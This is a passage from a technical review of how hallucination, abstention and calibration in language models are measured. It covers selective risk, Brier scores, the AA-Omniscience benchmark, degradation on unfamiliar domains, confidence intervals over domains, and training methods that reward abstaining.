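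| Confidence | Result | Coverage if the model stops here | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 90% | Right | 40% | 0% |
| 80% | Wrong | 60% | 33% |
| 60% | Right | 80% | 25% |
| 40% | Wrong | 100% | 40% |

The area under the curve is roughly the average of the last column, about 0.20 here, and a smaller area is better. With three right answers and two wrong ones, the smallest possible area is 0.13, which requires the model to be more confident in every right answer than in either wrong one. The difference, about 0.07, is the excess area. It is more useful than the raw area for judging how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, because the raw area also grows when the model gets fewer answers right.

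A method can separate right from wrong answers well on average and still miss errors that a model makes consistently. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. One of their methods, semantic entropy, asks a model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and measures how much they vary. On trivia questions, it scored 0.844 at separating Qwen3 4B's right and wrong answers, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet many of the wrong answers had an entropy of about zero, because the model had made the same mistake every time. No cut-off on semantic entropy alone could remove those errors without also removing right answers that had the same entropy.

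Phillips and colleagues therefore also tested whether a system could keep its selective risk, the error rate on the questions it answers, below a target. They chose the cut-off for abstaining on one set of questions and measured the actual risk on another. With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, methods based only on entropy could not bring the risk below 15% unless the model abstained on nearly everything. Adding a probe trained to predict whether the answer was correct helped considerably.

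Besides the area, a benchmark can usefully report the coverage a model can reach at a fixed selective risk. In the five-question example, a user who accepts errors in at most 10% of the answers given can get answers to 40% of the questions. This figure is easier to act on than an area of 0.20.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

Calibration error measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Researchers group the model's answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average these gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, the gap for that group is 20 points.

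A perfectly calibrated model may be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Three invented models each give 100 answers, of which 60 are right:

| Model | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | Score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| D | 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 30% on 50 (15 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 30 |
| E | 95% on the 60 right answers, 85% on the 40 wrong ones | 0.37 | 0.29 | −60 |

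The last column assumes that each model answers only when its confidence exceeds 75%. Model C is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to trust. It abstains on every question because its confidence never exceeds 75%. Model D is equally well calibrated and far more useful.

Model E has the opposite problem. It is badly overconfident, but it is always more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, so its risk-coverage curve would be the best possible. A confidence cut-off of 90% would remove every error.

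The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, reflects both qualities. For each answer, researchers take the stated confidence q as a number from 0 to 1, subtract the result y (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong) and square the difference:

Brier score = average of (q − y)²

Lower Brier scores are better. Model C's score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. A model gets its best expected score by stating its true chance of being right.

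The Brier score is closely related to the penalty rule. As Moon notes, threshold scores of this kind are the building blocks of proper scoring rules, the family to which the Brier score belongs. Suppose that a model answers whenever its stated confidence is above the target, and that abstaining earns t points. Its average score per question, over all targets from 0 to 1, is then

(1 + accuracy − Brier score)/2

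This gives 0.68 for model C, 0.725 for model D and about 0.655 for model E. The Brier score therefore summarises how well a model would do across all possible targets if it acted on its stated confidence. Many models don't, so researchers still have to score the decisions models actually make.

Models whose confidence resembles model E's can often be repaired. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues note in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* that raw uncertainty scores may rank answers well and still mean little to a user. One of their remedies is to group a separate set of graded answers by uncertainty score, then use each group's average quality as the confidence for new answers with similar scores. A drawback is that this can change how the method ranks the answers.

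Calibration error doesn't measure hallucination, as Kalai and colleagues show with two hypothetical models that give every answer 0% confidence. The model whose answers are all wrong hallucinates constantly but is perfectly calibrated, while the one whose answers are all correct never hallucinates but has the worst possible calibration.

If researchers measure calibration only on the questions each model answered, a model that abstains often will be scored on a different set of questions from one that rarely abstains. They can avoid this by using each model's best guess on every question.

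### What AA-Omniscience measures

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that subtracts errors from correct answers. It comes from Artificial Analysis, which independently tests AI models. The first version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy.

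The models answer from memory. The prompt asks them to say when they don't know an answer, because this is better than giving a wrong one, but it doesn't state the penalty for a wrong answer. Another model sorts the responses into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heat content of coal coke to one decimal place, which is 24.8. An answer of "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

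The main score is the Omniscience Index:

100 × (correct − incorrect)/all questions

This is the penalty rule with a target of 0.5, so model A would score 20 and model B would score 40. The index ranges from −100 to 100, and a model that always abstains scores 0.

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that always abstained would have ranked fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy (39%, compared with 36% for Claude 4.1 Opus) but lost more points to errors. Jackson and colleagues considered halving the penalty to encourage answering, which would lower the confidence target to one third.

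Scores have risen quickly since then. Artificial Analysis at one point listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the leader on the first version of the benchmark with 33, and GPT-6 Astra later led with 44. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, so newer scores are not comparable with these. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the company's current board, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 67.

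Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate. The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), describes it as errors divided by errors plus abstentions. The full formula also includes partially correct answers in the denominator. The rate shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, which is quite different from how often its answers are wrong:

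| Measure | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct/all questions | 60% | 50% |
| Error rate | Errors/all questions | 40% | 10% |
| Selective risk | Errors/questions answered | 40% | 17% |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | Errors/questions not answered correctly | 100% | 20% |

A model that knows almost nothing can have a very low hallucination rate. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on a leaderboard for the first version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. It almost never gave a wrong answer when it lacked the right one. That is desirable, but a program that always printed "I don't know" would score 0%. On the current leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, both 4%, followed by another very small model, LFM3-1.7B, at 8%.

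Claude Fable 5.2, the leader on the main score, shows the opposite effect. It answered 79% of the questions correctly, and its net score of 67 implies that it got only about 12% wrong. Its hallucination rate must still have been near 57%, because that rate counts only the 21% or so of questions that it didn't answer correctly. The hallucination rate shows how often a model guesses when it should abstain, but someone choosing a model for factual questions also needs its accuracy and error rate.

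AA-Omniscience keeps 90% of its questions private to prevent leaks. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated, and the public scores were on average 0.2 points lower, so there is no sign that models gained from seeing the public questions. But the benchmark does not group its questions by distance from the training data, and it is designed to contain only questions with one correct answer.

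### Reporting the three item types

Ambiguous and unanswerable questions need different outcome categories from answerable ones. The preprint by Kalai and colleagues acknowledges that an error caused by a misunderstood question falls outside its definition, which looks only at the prompt and the response. One solution is to report the three item types in separate rows. These figures are invented, for one model and 100 questions of each type:

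| Item type | Ideal response | Plain abstention | Answers one reading only | False or unsupported answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 50 | 40 | – | 10 |
| Ambiguous | 20 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Unanswerable | 15 | 45 | – | 40 |

The ideal response to an answerable question is the correct answer. The ideal response to an ambiguous question is a specific clarifying question or an answer for each reading. If a question is unanswerable, the model has to identify what is wrong with it. A model makes an error if it wrongly rejects the premise of an answerable question, for example by claiming that Bethel Chapel never existed.

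The fourth column is needed for questions such as "In what year did the chapel in Askerfold open?" A model that replies "1868" has given the correct year for Bethel and ignored Salem. The answer is incomplete and might mislead someone, but it is not false in the way "1871" would be. Counting it as a hallucination would exaggerate how much the model makes up, while counting it as correct would hide that the model missed the ambiguity.

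Combining the rows into one error rate would make the result depend on the mix of questions. This model gives a false or unsupported answer to 60 of the 300 questions, or 20%. If the benchmark had 200 answerable questions and 50 of each other type, the rate would be 15%, even though the model behaved the same way. An overall rate would also hide the model's main weakness, accepting false premises.

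The penalty rule applies directly to the answerable row, where this model scores 20 at a target of 0.75. Researchers can extend the rule to the unanswerable row by giving 1 point for identifying the fault and 0 for a plain abstention, which would give the model 15 − 3 × 40, or −105. For ambiguous questions the points are more arbitrary, since it isn't obvious how many an answer to only one reading should get, so it is better to publish the counts.

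Risk-coverage curves, calibration error and the Brier score are easiest to interpret on answerable questions, because each best guess is either right or wrong. On unanswerable questions every definite answer is wrong, so reporting how often and how confidently the model gives one is enough.

### Should researchers rescore existing tests instead?

Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few specialised hallucination benchmarks will have little influence while the mainstream tests that developers use to choose and tune models reward guessing. Of the ten widely used evaluations they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing errors. They would prefer to add stated penalties for wrong answers to the mainstream tests.

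Their comparison with a simpler fault explains why. If a model begins too many replies with "Certainly", one new test can discourage the habit, because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests, whereas abstaining does. The drop in accuracy for all four models that checked their answers supports this argument, but it doesn't show how developers weigh the two kinds of test.

Events since the preprint suggest that a specialised test can become mainstream. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, Artificial Analysis removed MMLU-Pro and two other tests from version 4.0 of its general Intelligence Index and added AA-Omniscience, along with other new tests. AA-Omniscience was one of ten tests in version 4.2. Its inclusion gives developers a reason to reduce errors, but only a modest one if most of the other tests still reward guessing.

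Artificial Analysis has also changed the scoring of an existing test, much as Kalai and colleagues recommend. In the current version of its legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, work that contains a material hallucination receives no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

The objection applies most to the hope that one more benchmark will change how developers train models, and less to a benchmark meant to find out what models do in unfamiliar domains. Adding penalties to a test of familiar exam subjects would improve its incentives, but the test would still reveal little about how models answer questions on rural chapels. Researchers can rescore mainstream tests and also build benchmarks for unfamiliar domains, using the same stated targets for both.

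Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that stated targets are limited because people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it must be before it answers. Moon also found that a single line about how to abstain can change a model's behaviour far more than the target does. Benchmark designers should therefore also ask the questions without any scoring rule, to measure what an ordinary user would see.

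## How is graceful degradation measured?

A model degrades gracefully if, as questions become less familiar, its lost correct answers are replaced mostly by abstentions rather than errors. To measure this, researchers count the correct answers, errors and abstentions in each distance band, adjust the counts for grader error and compare them across bands. There is no standard measure of the change. The one below is an illustration, and a benchmark would have to publish other figures beside it because it has flaws.

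### Three models in two bands

Suppose we give each of three models 100 answerable questions from the near band and 100 from the far band. The counts are in the order correct/wrong/abstained.

| Model | Near band | Far band | Correct answers lost | Abstentions added | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 90/10/0 | 30/70/0 | 60 | 0 | 0% |
| Selective | 85/5/10 | 25/15/60 | 60 | 50 | 83% |
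| Over-cautious | 40/2/58 | 10/2/88 | 30 | 30 | 100% |

The last column is the share of lost correct answers that became abstentions:

share = (far abstentions − near abstentions)/(near correct − far correct)

Accuracy falls by 60 points for both the guesser and the selective model. The guesser gives errors in place of all 60 lost correct answers, while the selective model gives 50 abstentions and 10 errors. Real models can differ similarly. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7% because Llama abstained more often.

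The over-cautious model has the best share but is of little use even on familiar subjects, where it declines 58% of questions. Near-band coverage therefore has to appear next to the share. This coverage is 100% for the guesser, 90% for the selective model and 42% for the over-cautious one.

The share of correct answers lost can't be calculated for a model that always abstains, because it has none to lose. Training can produce such models. In their work on teaching models to fail gracefully, Arora and colleagues trained a small model to play Minesweeper, where it could play safe instead of risking a mine. One standard training method produced a model that never hit a mine but also never finished a board.

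They compared models by success rate and error rate. One model beats another if it is at least as good on both and better on one. Their own method finished 77.4% of boards and hit a mine on 6.0%, which clearly beats the 67.4% and 17.0% from rewarding success alone. But under this rule, no model beats the one that never finished a board, because no other model made so few errors. The rule also can't rank the guesser, the selective model and the over-cautious model in either band, because whichever model has more correct answers also has more errors.

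A model can have a high share and still give unreliable far answers. The selective model's selective risk rises from 5 in 90 (about 6%) to 15 in 40 (37.5%) on far questions. A user who asks it about a rural chapel and gets a year should expect that year to be wrong more than a third of the time. With a confidence target of 0.75, the model would score better by abstaining on every far question.

The over-cautious model looks safer, with 2 errors in 12 far answers, but that is a very small sample. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend Wilson's interval for small samples. The interval for far selective risk is about 5% to 45% for the over-cautious model and 24% to 53% for the selective model.

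### Does the model abstain on the right questions?

The share is a net figure because each band has its own questions, which makes it impossible to track whether a correct answer to one question becomes an abstention from near to far. The share exceeds 100% if errors fall, drops below zero if abstentions fall, and is very unstable if the model lost only a few correct answers.

The share can also be high when a model abstains at random. Randomly withholding 80 of the guesser's 100 far answers leaves about 6 correct answers and 14 errors. The guesser has then lost 84 correct answers and added 80 abstentions, for a share of 95%, yet 70% of its remaining answers are wrong, as before. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, similarly note that random abstention lowers hallucination rates without improving any decision.

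They therefore compare models at the same coverage. In their example, one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. These figures don't show which model abstains better, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. To compare the selective and over-cautious models in the near band, researchers would count the errors among the selective model's 42 most confident answers.

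A similar check works for one model in one band, if researchers also ask for its best guess on the questions it declined. Suppose the selective model's best guesses are right for 30 of the 100 far questions. It gave 25 of those as answers, so the guesses it withheld in its 60 abstentions were 5 correct and 55 wrong. About 92% of the abstentions avoided an error, compared with 70% if it had abstained at random, so the model did better than chance. The comparison with chance is needed because the percentage rises with difficulty. A model whose guesses were wrong on 95% of far questions could abstain at random and still avoid an error 95% of the time.

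These quantities determine selective risk:

selective risk = (e − (1 − c) × d)/c

Here e is the error rate the model would have if it answered every question, c is its coverage, and d is the share of its abstentions that avoided an error. For the selective model, the formula gives (0.7 − 0.6 × 0.917)/0.4, or 37.5%.

Zhang and colleagues' version adds a term to account for training that changes a model's answers as well as its abstentions. They used it to compare models trained to abstain with the original models plus a filter that withheld uncertain answers, at equal coverage. With the best filter, about 84% of abstentions were on questions the original model had answered wrongly, and the figure for the trained models was almost identical. The trained models still made fewer errors, mainly because they had become better at answering.

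### Unanswerable and ambiguous questions

Unanswerable questions have no correct answer, so the abstention rate on them should be high in the near band and stay high in every other band. If the rate falls in the farther bands, the model is accepting false premises more often on less familiar subjects.

A rise is harder to interpret, because a model that becomes more cautious about everything will also abstain on more unanswerable questions. It helps to set the two rates side by side. In this invented example, the answerable row comes from the selective model:

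| | Near band | Far band |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains on unanswerable questions | 80% | 85% |
| Abstains on answerable questions | 10% | 60% |
| Difference | 70 points | 25 points |

Abstention on unanswerable questions stayed high, as it should, but the model now treats answerable and unanswerable questions much more alike. Some of this is unavoidable, because a model that knows nothing about a chapel should abstain on both. The benchmark should therefore also report how often the model identified what was wrong with an unanswerable question. This rate is likely to fall as the model knows less about the subject.

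General caution seems to carry over from one type to the other. Arora and colleagues trained a model only on mathematics problems, with instructions that ranged from optimistic to careful, and tested it on AbstentionBench. The score they used falls when a model answers a question it should abstain from and when it abstains needlessly. As the instructions became more careful, the score rose from 0.472 to 0.677.

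If a question's wording is visibly ambiguous, as in "Who won?", a model should ask for clarification as often in unfamiliar domains as in familiar ones. If only someone who knows the subject would notice the ambiguity, the model will ask less often as the domain becomes less familiar. It then matters whether the model abstains instead or confidently answers one interpretation of the question.

### Plotting accuracy and calibration together

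Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) provide the historical model for this kind of measurement in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They applied 16 types of distortion, such as blur, to standard test images at five strengths. For each strength, they plotted the accuracy of several image classifiers in one graph and their calibration error in another. Box plots showed the spread of results across the 16 types, including the best and worst. The graphs showed whether confidence fell along with accuracy, and how much the results depended on the type of distortion.

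Both accuracy and calibration got worse with every method. To stay calibrated, the classifiers would have had to become less confident as they became less accurate. Temperature scaling, a common method, rescales a model's confidence using held-out data of the familiar kind. It worked well on undistorted and mildly distorted images, but its calibration error grew considerably as the distortion got stronger. On shifted advertising data, it gave a worse Brier score than making no adjustment. More recently, Moon's confidence filter had the same problem when it was adjusted on more familiar trivia and then did poorly on PopQA.

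Performance on familiar data was also a poor guide to performance under shift. On handwritten digits, the method with the lowest accuracy on ordinary images had by far the best Brier score once the images were heavily rotated or moved.

The classifiers are small and old, so the size of these drops is weak evidence of how much current language models would degrade. Ovadia and colleagues repeatedly distorted the same images, so the right answers never changed, but a benchmark of obscure domains needs new questions in every band and separate checks that they are equally hard. Their main graphs also don't show abstentions. A version for language models would plot correct answers, errors and abstentions, with calibration below.

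They treated inputs with no right label separately, as a benchmark should treat unanswerable questions. When they gave the digit classifiers images from a different collection, they plotted only confidence, since no answer could be correct. Most methods were highly confident on these images.

Calibration is worth measuring on the answers a model gives when it can abstain, as well as on all its best guesses. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) do this in *Calibrated Selective Classification* because users rely only on the predictions a model doesn't withhold. If the selective model stated 90% confidence in every answer it gave, it would be about 4 points underconfident in the near band, where 94% of its answers are right, and 27.5 points overconfident in the far band.

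### Slopes, worst bands and whole curves

One way to summarise the results is to fit a straight line to them, as Haller and colleagues did with their probe scores. But the slope doesn't show how good the model was to begin with. The over-cautious model's accuracy falls half as steeply as the guesser's, and a model that always abstained would have a flat line.

A straight line can also hide what happens in between. Here are the errors per 100 questions for two invented models:

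| Model | Near | Middle | Far | Slope per band | Worst band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 5 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| Peak in the middle | 5 | 30 | 15 | 5 | 30 |

With three equally spaced bands, the slope of the best-fitting line is half the difference between far and near. The middle band has no effect on it, so the slope would not show a peak there. Such a peak is plausible if a little knowledge encourages guessing, as *HalluHard* suggests.

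The slope also depends on how distance is measured. In the earlier table of invented domains, stations, theatres and schools are almost evenly spaced by bits per byte, at 0.66, 0.79 and 0.94. But page count falls by a factor of 48 from stations to theatres and by a factor of 13 from theatres to schools.

A worst-band score, the lowest score in any band, suits someone who needs a guaranteed minimum. It would expose the peak in the middle, but if it includes a penalty for errors, the ranking depends on the confidence target. At a target of 0.5, the far-band scores are −40 for the guesser, 10 for the selective model and 8 for the over-cautious one, so the selective model comes first. At 0.75, they are −180, −20 and 4, so the over-cautious model comes first. Adding an even more obscure band could lower every model's score, and the lowest of several noisy scores tends to underestimate the true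 minimum.

The whole curve has none of these problems, but it is harder to compare across thirty models. With three outcomes in each of six domains, it is only 18 numbers per model, so there is little excuse for leaving it out. A benchmark can publish those counts and add a slope or worst-band score that the researchers chose in advance.

### Why the domains are the sample

For a claim about far domains in general, the sampling unit is the domain rather than the question. Suppose the benchmark has six domains, two in each band, with 100 questions per domain. The far band then has 200 questions, but they all come from two domains, village schools and rural chapels. The chapel questions have a lot in common. For example, a historical society may have put its register online, which would help a model with most of them, or half the chapels may be called Bethel. Researchers would learn more about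 chapels from another 100 chapel questions, but very little about other far domains.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes the same problem in reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. DROP, for example, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages. Allowing for this grouping made the standard error of its scores, the usual measure of their random variation, about three times as large. If a model always got all of a passage's questions right or all of them wrong, each passage would count as a single observation.

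MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, give a formula for groups of equal size. The variance of an average grows by a factor of

1 + (M − 1) × ρ

where M is the number of questions per domain and ρ is the correlation between results within a domain. With 100 questions and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 5.95, so the 200 far questions are worth about 34 independent ones. Writing 1,000 questions per domain would raise that to 39, and no number of questions could raise it above 40. Adding domains helps much more. In total, 600 questions in six domains are worth about 101 independent ones, while 600 spread over 20 domains are worth about 245.

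Intervals that treat questions as independent are still reasonable for a claim about those six domains alone, but researchers should then say that the intervals apply only to those domains. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), for example, states that its intervals don't cover how results would look on a different sample of datasets.

### Confidence intervals with six domains

These invented error counts for the selective model, out of 100 questions per domain, match its averages in the near and far bands:

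| Band | First domain | Second domain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | National museums: 3 | Big-city stations: 7 | 5 |
| Middle | Small-town theatres: 8 | Small-town libraries: 12 | 10 |
| Far | Village schools: 9 | Rural chapels: 21 | 15 |

Errors rise by 10 points between the near and far bands. The 95% margin of error depends on what the researchers treat as the sample:

| Method | Estimated rise |
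|---|---|
| All near and far questions as independent | 10 ± 6 points |
| Two near domains against two far ones | 10 ± 27 points |
| Straight line through all six domains | 10 ± 13 points |

Only the first interval excludes zero. The second is wide partly because the two far domains differ a lot, and partly because four domains are too few to estimate well how much domains vary, so a t-test multiplies the standard error by 4.3 instead of the usual 1.96. The straight-line estimate is more precise because it also uses the middle band, but it assumes that errors rise evenly with distance.

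Resampling doesn't solve the problem. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by redrawing the data at random many times, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the result each time. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) redraws whole tasks instead of the individual steps within them, which is the right approach when there are many tasks. But with only two far domains, each redraw contains schools twice, chapels twice or one of each, so the average can only be 9, 21 or 15. The bootstrap can't account for other far domains that might fall outside that range.

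A permutation test has a similar limit. It reshuffles the labels "near" and "far" and counts how often the shuffled labels produce a gap at least as large as the real one. There are only six ways to label two of four domains "far", so the p-value cannot be below one in six, however large the gap.

Bowyer and colleagues tested several kinds of interval on simulated data in which questions came in groups. With little data, standard intervals contained the true accuracy less often than they should have, even after an adjustment for grouping. Only a Bayesian model in which each group had its own accuracy was reliable at every sample size. This model had an advantage because the researchers had generated the data from the same kind of model. With two domains per band, its results would also depend heavily on the prior assumption about how much domains vary.

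There is no agreed minimum number of domains. *GYROval* (2026) cites a common threshold of about 50 groups, and reports that with 11 to 20 groups, tests designed to have a 5% false-alarm rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. MacKinnon and colleagues reject any fixed number. In their experience, 20 groups can be enough if they are alike, and 200 can be too few if they are not.

They also recommend leaving out each group in turn. Without the chapels, the rise in errors is only 4 points, and without the schools it is 16, so readers should know that the result depends heavily on one domain. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) gives a real example. When the researchers redrew their set of tasks at random, one model came first 52% of the time, but this fell to 27% after they removed a single task.

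Some measures are uncertain even within one domain because they depend on a model's errors, and a good model makes few. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) asked 33 models 250 questions in each of six domains. Claude Opus 4.6 got only 8 of the humanities questions wrong. It scored 0.70 on how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is guessing, but the interval ran from 0.42 to 0.94. Near-band results of this kind will often be too noisy to compare with far-band ones.

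Comparisons between models are more reliable. Miller recommends taking the difference between two models' results on the same questions, so that whatever makes a question hard for both largely cancels out. The same method works for domains. Suppose the guesser makes 8 errors on museums, 12 on stations, 62 on schools and 78 on chapels, which is 5, 5, 53 and 57 more than the selective model. The guesser's errors therefore rise by 50 points more than the selective model's, with a margin of about ±9, even though the benchmark has only two domains in each band.

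## Do models abstain more as questions become less familiar?

The studies that come closest to answering this found that models abstained more on unfamiliar questions, but a larger share of the answers they did give were still wrong. Training can make models more cautious. However, few of these studies measured how far the questions were from the training data, and most only switched from one dataset to another.

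### Overconfidence on a new dataset

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained BERT, a small model by today's standards, to answer SQuAD questions by picking a phrase from a paragraph. They tested it on an even mix of SQuAD questions and questions from one of five other datasets. It got 81% right on SQuAD, between 40% and 48% on four of the others, and 18% on the fifth. Abstaining on every question from a new dataset would therefore have discarded many correct answers.

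The simplest alternative is to abstain whenever the model gives its best answer a low probability. These probabilities were lower on the new datasets, but still too high. When the model gave an answer a probability of 60%, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% elsewhere. Any single cut-off therefore let through too many errors on unfamiliar questions or withheld too many correct answers on familiar ones.

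To correct this, Kamath and colleagues trained a calibrator, a second program that predicts whether the model's answer is right. It used the lengths of the passage and the answer, along with the model's five highest probabilities. They compared how many questions each method could answer while keeping 80% of its answers correct:

| Method | Questions answered |
|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 48.2% |
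| The same, after also training the model on another dataset | 51.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD alone | 53.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and another dataset | 56.1% |
| Best possible ranking of the original model's answers | 74.9% |

The calibrator was never tested on the extra dataset, so training on one unfamiliar dataset helped it with another. It helped most when the two were alike, such as two trivia datasets that both used snippets from web pages. Passage length was also important, and without it the best calibrator could answer only 51.7% of the questions. Since passages in different datasets tend to differ in length, the calibrator may partly have learned to recognise the dataset. It could not use passage length in this way on short questions without a passage.

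The calibrator had almost no advantage when all the test questions came from one source. So in a benchmark with distance bands, a model's confidence could work well within each band even if a single cut-off failed across them. Researchers should draw a risk-coverage curve for all the bands together as well as one for each band.

Strict grading explains some of the apparent overconfidence. Kamath and colleagues inspected 100 of the most confident errors on TriviaQA and found that 62 were valid alternative answers or slightly longer or shorter versions of the reference answer.

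### What models fall back on

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) proposes an explanation for how a model responds when it doesn't know the answer. Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model on example questions and responses. If the model already knows the relevant facts, it can learn to retrieve them, but if it doesn't, it can still lower its training loss by learning what responses to such questions usually look like. It then gives this kind of response, a "blind guess" that doesn't depend on the particular question, whenever a later question is unfamiliar.

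A model fine-tuned on the opening years of hundreds of chapels absent from its pretraining data can learn to answer with a nineteenth-century year, even though it can't connect each chapel with its year. When asked about another unfamiliar chapel, it gives a plausible year. If the fine-tuning examples had paired those chapels with "I don't know", it would have learned to give that answer instead.

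Kang and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 7B, changing only how they trained it on unfamiliar examples. In one experiment, they used multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When the correct answers to the unfamiliar training examples were spread evenly across A, B, C and D, the model's predictions on unfamiliar test questions also approached an even split. When the correct answers to those examples were only B or C, the predictions approached half B and half C.

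They also trained three versions of the model on TriviaQA:

| Training examples labelled "I don't know" | Effect as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| None | More wrong answers |
| The unfamiliar ones | More abstentions |
| The same number, chosen regardless of familiarity | No change in how often the model abstained |

The last row shows that the training data must pair abstentions with questions that the model being trained can't answer, so labels made for one model may be wrong for another.

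Changing the reward had a similar effect in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores for its own responses. A correct answer scored 2 points and a wrong one −3. When abstaining also scored −3, the model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions, and when abstaining scored 0, it increasingly abstained. This is because a random guess among four options scores an average of 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. The reward that gives 0 for abstaining is equivalent to a confidence target of 0.6.

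In longer texts, a model can abstain by omitting unfamiliar details rather than refusing to write anything. Kang and colleagues trained models to write plot summaries, using a reward model that scored true claims up and false ones down. The reward model could also be wrong about unfamiliar films, so they trained a cautious version that tended to give low scores in such cases. The share of true claims rose from 45% with ordinary fine-tuning to 54% with a standard reward model and 80% with the cautious one. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, the ordinarily fine-tuned model invented a furry yellow dog who lives with a boy called Jimmy. The model trained with the cautious reward model wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets, which was much closer, although it was a television programme.

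In these experiments, the researchers measured how unfamiliar each TriviaQA question was by sampling 12 answers from the pretrained model and counting the wrong ones. This graded measure shows behaviour changing gradually, but it measures difficulty for one model, not distance from its training data, so a trick question about a famous film would count as unfamiliar. Kang and colleagues also say that their account best fits entirely unfamiliar questions and that partly familiar ones need more study. *HalluHard* found more guessing on obscure real subjects, which are often partly familiar, than on invented ones.

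### Can a model tell how obscure a subject is?

To abstain more on obscure subjects, a model needs an internal signal of how familiar a subject is. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, looked for such a signal in 12 open models, using 1,440 Polish entities sorted into ten groups by Wikipedia page views, along with invented names. Page views are a reasonable substitute for familiarity. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.70 across 22 models between an entity's page views and the probability a model gives its name.

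Probes trained on the models' internal activity distinguished real entities from invented ones in all four model families. They were much less consistent at predicting how well known a real entity was. The average correlation with page views was between 0.28 and 0.57 for models in two families adapted to Polish, but at most 0.11 for Gemma 4 and Qwen3. If a model has an internal signal that an entity is invented but almost none that it is obscure, we would expect it to abstain on invented chapels and guess about real ones. However, the probes may have missed a signal, and Polish page views may be a poor guide to what Gemma and Qwen were trained on.

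A model can also have such a signal without acting on it. Brzezinka distinguishes a model's internal familiarity with an entity from its policy for abstaining based on that familiarity. Kang and colleagues changed that policy in their experiments.

Even a model that recognised every unfamiliar subject, and abstained only on those, would still produce some hallucinations in the near band. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates errors that draw on what a model has learned about a subject from errors that don't. The first kind made up 1% of responses about the least viewed subjects and 14% of responses about the most viewed.

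### Training models to fail gracefully

In their work on failing gracefully, Arora and colleagues gave a model 1 point for a correct answer, c points for abstaining and 0 for an error. Kalai and colleagues use the same scoring in their Nature paper, so c is the confidence target.

Standard reinforcement learning often failed with this reward. In the first test, a small network had to cross a maze or retreat to a safe square that was easy to reach. With c at 0.4, two common methods, GRPO and RLOO, soon produced a network that always retreated. With c lowered to 0.1, the network trained with RLOO stopped retreating altogether. Language models had the same problem. With c at 0.4, RLOO trained Qwen3 1.7B to abstain on every mathematics problem in its training set.

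These methods learn by comparing the rewards of several attempts at the same problem. Once a model nearly always abstains, nearly all its attempts earn the same reward, so there is little to push it back towards answering. Arora and colleagues prove that this push shrinks towards zero as any one outcome becomes certain. They therefore trained their models to maximise a different quantity:

(1 − c) × ln P(correct) + c × ln P(no error)

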